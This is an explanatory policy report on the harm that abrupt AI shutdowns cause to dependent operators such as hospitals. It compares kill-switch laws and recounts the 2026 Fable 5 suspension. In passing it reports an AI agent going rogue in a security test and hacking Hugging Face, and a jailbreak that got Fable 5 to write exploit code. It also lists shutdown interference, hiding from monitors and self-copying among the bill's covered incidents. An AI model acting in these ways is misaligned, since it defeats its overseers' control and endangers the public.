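# Harms caused by abruptly shutting down AI systems that others depend on

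## How can switching off an AI system cause harm?

Shutting down an AI system means deliberately stopping it from working for some or all of its users. Companies that run AI models can already do this, and some legislators want to guarantee that they always can. A *stop mandate* is a legal duty to be able to shut an AI system down, or a legal power to order a shutdown. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one. A newer example, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached the US Congress in late July 2026 and would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

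The case for such laws is that an AI system might escape its operators' control, or give criminals or hostile states help that nobody should have. But by the time anyone wants to stop a system, other people may depend on it. The *provider* is the company that runs an AI model and offers it to others. A *dependent operator* is an organisation, such as a hospital or benefits agency, whose own service needs the provider's AI to work normally. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. These are all *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm safety, public health, security or the economy.

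### The objection

Shutting down an AI system to remove a hazard also removes a service. Most of the people who lose the service did not create the hazard, and some of them can be harmed. For example, an ambulance may reach a patient late because the AI dispatch software has been shut down. The patient did not misuse or choose the AI, probably did not know it was in use, and had no way to prepare for losing it.

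The objection is stronger for two further reasons. Whoever orders the stop is likely to understand the danger much better than the situation of the dependents, and so may not consider the harm to them at all. That harm also grows over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which leaves fewer opportunities for people to step in. A shutdown power that seems to carry little risk when a legislature creates it may therefore cause great harm by the time an official uses it.

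Even people who want providers to be able to switch off AI systems acknowledge that doing so can cause serious harm. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers build the capacity to restrict access to a model quickly, up to removing it altogether. They also warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in certain industries, may cause loss of life or significant economic harm. Bambauer and Nguyen (2026) oppose kill switches in the Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They argue that a kill switch would not fix the problem its backers worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and they would put the effort into testing, security and resilience instead. Their objections that a rogue system could evade the switch and that a shutdown could harm bystanders should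 be considered separately, because the second applies even if the switch works perfectly.

Stopping an AI system may still be right, because a dangerous system left running may also injure people who had no part in building or buying it. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that society at large would bear the losses from a catastrophe while developers and their direct customers keep most of the profit from normal operation, so the market may stop systems too rarely. But stopping a system also causes harm, and some of it falls on outsiders. How much falls on them depends first on what exactly is switched off.

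### What "shutting down" can mean

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes. Companies have a range of controls instead. One commercial product, Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch", lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) or a whole company's account. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty measures, which run from blocking individuals to destroying the model. Five levels cover most of the ground:

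| Action | What stops | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | A single conversation or task | One user, who can often start again |
| Block one user | All access for one person or company | That customer, and everyone the customer serves |
| Disable a capability | One function, such as browsing the web or acting without supervision | Users who needed that function |
| Withdraw a model | One model, wherever its provider offers it | Everyone who built on that model |
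| Halt a data centre | Every machine on the site | All the site's customers, including any who had nothing to do with the dangerous system |

The rows are ordered from narrow to broad, but a narrower shutdown can do more harm than a broader one. For example, if the "one user" is a software vendor with four hundred hospitals as clients, blocking its account cuts off all of them.

Providers can also slow a service down without stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a network of AI agents uses a company's model to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company limits the number of prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, on a list it made beforehand. In another of their scenarios, attackers bypass a model's filters and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers exempting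 the listed customers again, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue using it. So a provider with finer controls may still find that only a full shutdown will contain a particular emergency.

A provider can withdraw one model without affecting its others. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic told customers that they were losing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but would keep every other Anthropic model. SB 1047 defined a broader action, *full shutdown*, as ceasing to train and operate a covered model and every derivative that its developer controls.

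Halting a data centre does the most collateral damage. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption at data centres could set off cascading failures across other critical systems. Halting one is also slow, at least in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway system quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

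### Who is at the end of the chain

Suppose a provider trains a language model, and a cloud company hosts it and resells access. A software vendor pays for that access and builds a program that reads the notes nurses type when patients arrive at an emergency department, then sorts the waiting patients by urgency. A hospital buys the program. One Friday evening, the provider discovers that the model will help people make weapons, and an executive withdraws it within the hour.

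At the hospital, the list of patients stops updating. Staff can sort patients by hand if somebody notices the list is out of date and enough people on the shift have done the job without it. The executive knows none of this, because the provider deals with the cloud company, which has only the vendor's billing account. The vendor has a contract with the hospital but may not have heard that the night staff gave up their paper list last spring. The hospital may not know whose model the program uses.

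The chain in this example is invented, but real providers can also be unable to see who depends on their models. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes AI services in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it and another builds the application, and each can generally see and control only the part it manages. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells several companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Security*, a guidance page for developers, those companies have no access to customers' prompts, the models' replies or Bedrock's service logs. AWS keeps some prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse but, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, does not share them with outside providers. This confidentiality is valuable, especially when prompts contain medical records, but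 it also prevents a provider from searching its model's traffic to find the emergency departments that use it.

Outside researchers also struggle to trace who depends on an AI system. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Their map is the most direct attempt to see the whole chain, but they call it necessarily incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. It would miss links such as a hospital's contract with a small software vendor. The list of safety-critical customers that O'Brien and colleagues propose has a similar limit, since a provider can list only the customers it can identify. They acknowledge that people who use a customer's application are harder to identify than paying customers, and that finding them may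 require identity checks and data sharing between companies.

In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 American hospitals, 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Among the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health records. These figures measure adoption, but a hospital can adopt a tool without needing it.

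An operator that depends on an AI service may have no legal claim against anyone when the service stops. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal briefing for British businesses, explains that most AI contracts let a provider suspend a service that has become unlawful, usually without liability. It cites Anthropic's standard terms as an example.

### What sets the size of the harm

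The same shutdown can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on where it happens. The difference comes mostly from how deeply people rely on the system, how fast it stops, whether they have a substitute, and how many of them lose it at once.

How much people rely on an AI system depends on what it does and how long it has been doing it. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed model might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water. In hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that the most common use of AI, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. If that stops, clinicians write their own notes and finish late. But 70% of hospitals also used AI to predict which inpatients were likely to deteriorate or face other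 risks, and losing those warnings is more serious. As for time, O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

How quickly a system is stopped determines who can prepare. The *wind-down period* is the time between the decision to stop a system and the moment it stops completely. If that period were a week, the hospital in the example could bring in extra nurses and print forms, but if it were an hour, staff would find out only when the screen froze. Speed matters most where the work cannot be delayed. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, a medical review, describes fertility clinics that use cloud-based AI to help time drug injections and embryo transfers. A clinic that loses the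 service must go back to its manual protocol that same day, because the timing of treatment depends on the patient's body.

A good substitute can prevent most of the harm that a sudden shutdown would cause to people who rely heavily on an AI system. NEPIC suggests another AI provider, older technology or manual work, and recommends older AI models where they are good enough, since governments have less reason to disable them. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it cannot tell whether they share the newer model's fault. Substitutes may also work only for a short time. In NEPIC's example, an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

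A shutdown can do more harm when many organisations depend on the same system, because they would otherwise back one another up. A hospital that loses its software can send ambulances to the next hospital, unless that one has lost the same software. Customers who all switch to a rival provider in the same hour may overwhelm it. Cen and colleagues describe how a local shock can spread through a whole system when a few organisations control the flow of something that many others need.

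### Deliberate stops and outages

Providers have rarely withdrawn a widely used model without warning, so most of the practical evidence comes from unintended outages. A deliberate shutdown could do less harm than an outage, because whoever orders it can choose the hour, warn customers and spare the most vulnerable of them. But it could also do more harm, because engineers start repairing an outage at once, whereas a deliberate shutdown lasts until somebody decides that the danger has passed. The reason for the shutdown may also rule out the obvious replacement.

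Outages are evidence of the harm a deliberate shutdown could cause, because an operator that depends on the system experiences the first hours of both in much the same way, as its requests fail. An outage shows which services break, how soon, and whether the backup plan works in practice. It is a weaker guide to what happens in the third week. It also doesn't show the benefit of a deliberate shutdown, since an outage removes no hazard.

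### Terms from engineering

Engineers have long had to decide what a machine should do when part of it fails, and their vocabulary is useful for AI.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain after a fault without causing serious harm. A car parked on the hard shoulder is usually in one. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, stress that nobody can judge whether a state is safe by examining the system alone, because others around it may have to adapt. When an automated car pulls over, other drivers have to steer around it. An AI model that has stopped running can do no further damage itself, but if an emergency department relied on it, whether the stop was safe depends on how well the department can cope without it.

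A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state, often by stopping, when something goes wrong. In a lift, electric current holds the brake open, so if the power fails the brake closes and the car stays where it is.

A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner's flight controls have to work this way because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so they have backup computers and power. Stolte and colleagues use the term more strictly, only for systems that lose no performance.

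*Graceful degradation* means losing functions in a planned order, the least essential first, instead of all at once. A phone with a low battery dims its screen and stops background updates but still makes calls. Many cars have a "limp-home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed after an engine fault.

A *fallback* is whatever takes over the essential work when the main system stops. For an AI service, it might be an older model, another provider, simple software or people. It helps only if it is ready before the main system stops and can handle the workload.

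## What do shutdown laws say about the damage a shutdown can do?

A useful test of a shutdown law is whether it requires anyone to prepare a fallback. Legislators in California, Montana, Washington, London and Brussels have drafted rules about stopping AI systems. Several of the drafts mention disruption, but they generally require only that a company or an official consider it. The first version of a Montana bill contained the clearest requirement to keep a working fallback, but the legislature removed it before the bill became law.

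### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these would have been models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost above $100 million, or made by extensively retraining such a model for more than $10 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required that before training started, a developer have, among other things, the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (section 22603(a)(2)(A)).

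Under the next subparagraph, (a)(2)(B), a developer carrying out a full shutdown had to "take into account, as appropriate, the risk" that the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under (a)(3)(H), the developer also had to describe in detail the conditions in which it would carry out a full shutdown. This description had to be in its *safety and security protocol*, a plan that each developer had to write, follow and publish in redacted form.

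None of these provisions set out when a developer must shut a model down. SB 1047 also did not prescribe how to perform a full shutdown, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. An earlier version of the bill let California's Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown or the model's deletion if the model had caused harm or put public safety at imminent risk. Calvin, then policy counsel at the bill's co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August 2024 amendments removed the explicit references to both remedies, although courts could still issue injunctions. In most cases, then, the developer would have decided whether to shut a model down and how much the disruption mattered.

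Legislators appear to have added the clause about disruption in the summer of 2024, months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, summarises the shutdown duty without mentioning infrastructure. The blogger thezvi quotes the clause from the August text in *Guide to SB 1047*. The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July and 19 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Calvin's overview of the August changes does not mention the clause, which suggests that it was added in June or July. This evidence is weak, because both the overview and the committee's summary may have left out small changes.

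It is also unclear who asked for the clause. Calvin says the August amendments in general responded to industry, academic and open-source groups. The blogger credits the AI company Anthropic with many of them, but does not link this clause to Anthropic or anyone else.

The definition of a full shutdown changed over the same summer. The committee's June summary defined it as ceasing "any of" training a covered model, operating one, or operating the derivatives that the developer controlled. Under a literal reading, a developer that halted one training run would have completed a "full" shutdown. The final text, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows alongside the earlier versions, defined a full shutdown as ceasing all three and limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

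Because of that limit, a hospital running its own copy of a publicly downloadable model could have kept using it through a full shutdown. But the blogger points out that nobody could recall those copies if the model turned out to be dangerous.

### What the California clause left open

In the invented example given earlier, a hospital's list of emergency patients stopped updating on a Friday evening after an executive withdrew the model. If SB 1047 had been law, the executive would have had to consider disruption, but that might not have helped the hospital.

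One reason is that the duty applied "when enacting a full shutdown", which is too late to train staff or print forms. But the clause sits in a list of things that a developer must do before training a model, so a lawyer could have argued that developers had to plan for disruption in advance.

Another provision, (a)(3)(F), supports that reading because it required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer would meet its obligations under the chapter, which included taking disruption into account. On this reading, a developer would have had to write down a method for weighing disruption, follow it and let an outside auditor check compliance every year. Even this interpretation, the most demanding the text allows, would have produced only an account of how the developer would decide, and the hospital would still have needed something to use in place of the software.

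The bill did not define "as appropriate" or name anyone to judge what was appropriate, so the judgement fell first to the developer. In an emergency, a developer could reasonably have decided that even one more hour of operation was too dangerous, and given disruption no weight. That freedom has a sensible purpose, since a strict duty to avoid disruption might delay an urgently needed shutdown. But a developer that had made no effort to find out who depended on its model could have relied on the same phrase.

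The duty to "take into account" a risk is also weak, because a developer can consider the risk and then proceed as planned. The bill did not require developers to warn customers, allow a wind-down period or keep an older model ready.

The clause also covered only part of the harm. Under the bill, infrastructure was critical only if its loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". Losing one emergency department's patient list might not be debilitating for California as a whole. The definition would normally have excluded most ordinary businesses and a hospital in Nevada, even if the hospital used the same program.

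The bill mentioned the risk of shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer might have treated some versions differently. It could perhaps have switched off a chatbot first and the version used by a grid operator last, but it could not have left the grid operator's version running indefinitely, because a full shutdown included every derivative under the developer's control.

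The bill would have given developers clearer legal reasons to fear shutting a model down too late than too abruptly. After the August amendments, developers would have faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. An abrupt shutdown that injured patients might have qualified, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer failed to take disruption into account "as appropriate". The bill was much more specific about damage done by a running model. Its "critical harms" included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They were limited to harms that a model caused or materially enabled, which would not naturally include harm from losing access to a model.

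The bill contained no fallback duty partly because of whom it regulated. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill placed almost no obligations on anyone except developers and the operators of large computing clusters. A hospital's fallback depends on its own staff, equipment and training, and the bill did not regulate hospitals. Legislators could still have required developers to help, for instance by giving notice or maintaining an earlier model.

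The published protocol was the closest thing to advance warning, since a hospital or its software vendor could have read it to learn what might trigger a shutdown. But developers could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, and readers could not have learned from the shutdown conditions how long the wind-down period would be.

### The veto and SB 53

CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the shutdown duty would make it harder for developers to release open-source models, because they might be liable for uses they could not control. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, warned that the kill switch, along with rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from American cloud companies. Neither of these industry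 objections concerned the harm to a hospital or grid operator when a model stopped.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A key question in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was whether the law should cover models based on their cost and computing power or on the actual risks they pose. That question has little to do with whether the disruption clause was adequate.

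In 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, so it has no clause about the damage a shutdown could do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed infrastructure in a 2025 analysis that looks back at SB 1047, but as something that an autonomous AI model might itself disrupt.

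### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test. The agent triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face.

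Lieu's office published a copy, dated 13 July, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Like SB 1047, the bill sets a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. It also applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's news report on the introduced bill, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties.

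The bill treats disruption differently in its two main parts, which are a rule written in advance and an order issued in an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to make the rule, and would have to revisit it annually. It must require companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system from processing requests
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
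- shut the system down

While writing the rule, the Secretary "shall consider" the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider a graduated framework that matches the response to how severe and immediate the danger is. The options include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. Another option is to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or to an earlier version of the AI.

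This goes further than SB 1047 because an official would have to think about disruption before any emergency, and fallbacks are among the options to consider. But the Secretary could study fallbacks, leave them out of the rule and still comply with the law. The same is true of throttling, or slowing a system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release, describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but the 13 July text lists throttling only among the measures that the Secretary must consider.

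Even if the Secretary included fallbacks in the rule, it would bind the AI company, and the operation that relies on the AI usually belongs to someone else. A provider could keep an older model running and redirect customers' requests to it, but a hospital that needed extra nurses on the night shift would have to arrange them itself.

The timetable could also cause problems. Officials would have 90 days to write a binding rule that accounts for who depends on these systems, which is hard to find out, as the previous section showed. They would have until day 180 to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to maintain the switch for three months before they get the government's advice on using it.

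### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

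The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That gives some protection to operators who depend on the system, since a minor incident would not justify a drastic response. But the test weighs the order only against the incident, not against the damage a shutdown would do. Suppose a model helps run ambulance dispatch in fifty cities, and somewhere else it begins copying itself without permission. A complete shutdown might be proportionate to the copying even if it disrupted dispatch in all fifty cities. The bill sets a threshold of ten deaths for harm caused by an AI system but sets none for harm caused by shutting one down.

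The Secretary could still consider the effect on ambulances, and might well do so. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but not the departments that oversee health or energy, whose staff would know more about what hospitals and power companies could tolerate.

Once the order arrives, the company must tell each operator or user about it and how it might affect them, "as soon as practicable" and only "to the extent practicable". The bill sets no minimum warning period, so the notice could arrive after the service has stopped. The notice could also fail to reach a hospital that buys its software through a vendor and a cloud company. Breaching the bill's emergency provisions, including this duty, can cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The same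 penalty gives companies a strong reason to carry out the order quickly.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A service could therefore be down for a week before the company gets its first decision. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no equivalent right to appeal to hospitals and other operators that depend on the service, although they may have the most urgent reason to appeal.

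The bill also has no procedure for restarting a system and no expiration date for orders. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but does not have to report the damage the shutdown caused. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the proposal raises concerns about business continuity.

In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected him caucus chair.

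### The UK's "last-resort powers"

In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed a new clause, NC12, for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow regulations to give a Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of an entire data centre or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, sponsored the clause.

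The power applies in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that AI has caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services. Disruption is therefore a reason to shut AI down, but the clause does not expressly require anyone to consider whether the shutdown would cause the same kind of disruption.

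This omission is striking because of the systems the clause covers. Under the clause, a data centre "uses or deploys" an AI system if the system is available to many people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. A system that a hospital network relies on clearly qualifies, so the minister could switch it off. Shutting down the whole data centre would also suddenly remove a large electrical load, which can create problems for the grid.

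NC12 is more thorough than the American bills about ensuring that a shutdown order can be carried out. Regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, provide secure communication channels for the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The stated purpose of the exercises is to ensure that a data centre can receive an order safely and carry it out. An exercise could achieve this without testing whether the data centre's customers could cope with a shutdown.

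Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the clause covers restarting. Before reopening, a data centre would have to follow a "post-mortem" process that includes reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. This protects the public from a hasty restart but could prolong the outage, so dependent operators would need fallbacks that can run for longer.

The minister would have to send Parliament the order and the reasons for it within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Separate enforcement powers would let officials close premises or turn off systems when they reasonably believe that somebody is breaking the regulations, has broken them or may be about to. If officials used these powers, the data centre operator or provider could apply to the High Court, which could order compensation. The clause does not expressly give the same right to a company that obeyed the original order or to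 a customer that lost its service.

As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not considered the amendment, according to Parliament's website. The amendment only authorises ministers to make regulations, so they could later add a duty to weigh disruption, but it does not require them to.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with stopping AI systems from the user's side. It has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in running road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and programs that sort emergency patients by urgency. The invented hospital's software would therefore qualify as high-risk.

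Article 14(4)(e) requires, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, that the people overseeing such a system while it is in use be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state". "Safe state" is also the engineering term, and the wording makes the product's designers think about what happens when it stops, well before an emergency.

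However, the Act does not define a safe state. An industrial robot may be safe with its arm locked in place. For patient-sorting software, a safe state might require a clear warning on the screen and a printed copy of the latest list, but a designer could read the term more narrowly and ensure only that the program closes without corrupting its data.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they are free to use another method.

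Both articles are mainly about a hospital's ability to stop its own software safely. They do not directly address what happens when another company withdraws the model the software runs on, though a well-designed product might handle both events the same way.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

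### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's law mainly restricts the government. It requires any state limit on the lawful use of computing resources to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the 2025 bill behind it also contained rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and the original version of those rules had the most specific fallback duties in any of the texts.

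As introduced, the bill required an organisation using AI to control such infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The organisation had to consider, as appropriate, the disruption a full shutdown might cause, a requirement worded very closely to SB 1047's. It also had to maintain a policy with a fallback mechanism and a plan for operating without the AI, and to review and test that policy every year.

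This put the duty on the organisation best able to fulfil it. A water company knows which pumps its AI controls and who can run them by hand, whereas the AI's developer probably does not. The annual test also mattered because manual skills fade when nobody uses them.

The enacted version is much weaker. It requires the organisation to develop a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the AI, and to consider recognised national or international standards when doing so. It drops the explicit duties to be able to return to human control and to maintain a tested fallback, though a careful operator might still include both in its policy.

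### Who must consider disruption, and when

In most of these texts, the person who must consider disruption is not the person who could prepare a fallback.

| Law or bill | Who must consider disruption from a shutdown | When | Duty to have a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer | While carrying out a full shutdown | None |
| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Nobody, as it has no shutdown duty | Never | None |
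| H.R. 9917, advance rule (in committee, November 2026) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | While writing the rule, then annually | None unless the rule creates one |
| H.R. 9917, emergency order | Nobody expressly | Never | None |
| UK amendment NC12 (not yet considered on 3 June 2026) | Nobody expressly | Never | None unless regulations create one |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | The company responsible for the high-risk system, which must allow a halt in a safe state | During design | Optional: backup plans are one way to achieve resilience |
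| Montana, as introduced in 2025 | The organisation using AI to control infrastructure | While carrying out a full shutdown | Yes, with annual review and testing |
| Montana, as enacted in 2025 | Nobody expressly | Never | None expressly, only a general risk management policy |

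## What happened when governments ordered AI models withdrawn?

Governments can get an AI model withdrawn without a specific mandate to stop AI systems. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, against two models that Anthropic had just released. Earlier that year the government had told its own departments to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to get ChatGPT blocked in Italy. The three withdrawals differed in how much people relied on the AI, how fast it stopped, whether users had a substitute, and how many users lost it at once.

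### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's notice of 12 June give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The government's directive arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
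| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud companies to follow |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

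The suspension began with Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and is one of the company's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to check the findings, and that the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards.

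The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. On either account, customers had no part in the discussions.

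### Why a narrow order stopped everyone

The directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. It did not require Anthropic to shut the models down, and American customers could lawfully have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

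Blocking users by location would not have worked, because a French engineer in Boston connects from an American internet address and an American on holiday in Paris connects from a French one. Checking every account holder's passport would still have missed people who use the model through someone else's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that a company may have to control access through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to a restricted model. A foreign employee who uses such a tool is using the model too, perhaps without knowing which model it is.

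*Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic would not have needed to suspend everyone if it had already been able to bar people by citizenship. But the companies that host or resell the model, and their customers, would have had to do the same, which is much harder to ensure.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, just as providers often cannot tell which hospitals depend on them. When a provider can't identify the users an order covers, the order can force it to cut off everyone. H.R. 9917, a bill that followed six weeks later, would require the ability to suspend particular accounts, but that would not have solved this problem unless the accounts recorded nationality.

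The speed of the order also mattered. By 26 June the government had approved Mythos 5 for a limited set of US organisations, which suggests that a provider can offer selective access when it has two weeks and a short list of known customers. Anthropic had neither for Fable 5, which it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A wind-down period of even a few days might have let Anthropic keep some customers connected, although officials who believed the jailbreak was dangerous had a reason not to wait.

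### What users saw when the models stopped

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded the cut-off with a script that sent a short greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. The model replied as usual at 9:57 pm Eastern time. At 9:59 pm the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

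In this test, the service ended about four hours and forty minutes after the order arrived. Users had less time than that to prepare. IsDown (2026), a website that collects providers' status reports, logged Anthropic's announcement of the suspension at 8:50 pm, which left Willison a little over an hour. An engineer who happened to be watching on a Friday evening could have switched a program to another model in that time, but probably could not have tested whether the program still worked properly.

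The effect of the withdrawal depended on how people accessed the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), a trade newsletter's account, reports that running sessions began to fail and new requests fell back to Opus 4.8. It says Fable 5 disappeared from services including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces distinguishes new sessions, which opened with another model, from API calls that named Fable 5, which returned errors. Willison's log supports this, since the API suggested Opus 4.8 but did not switch to it.

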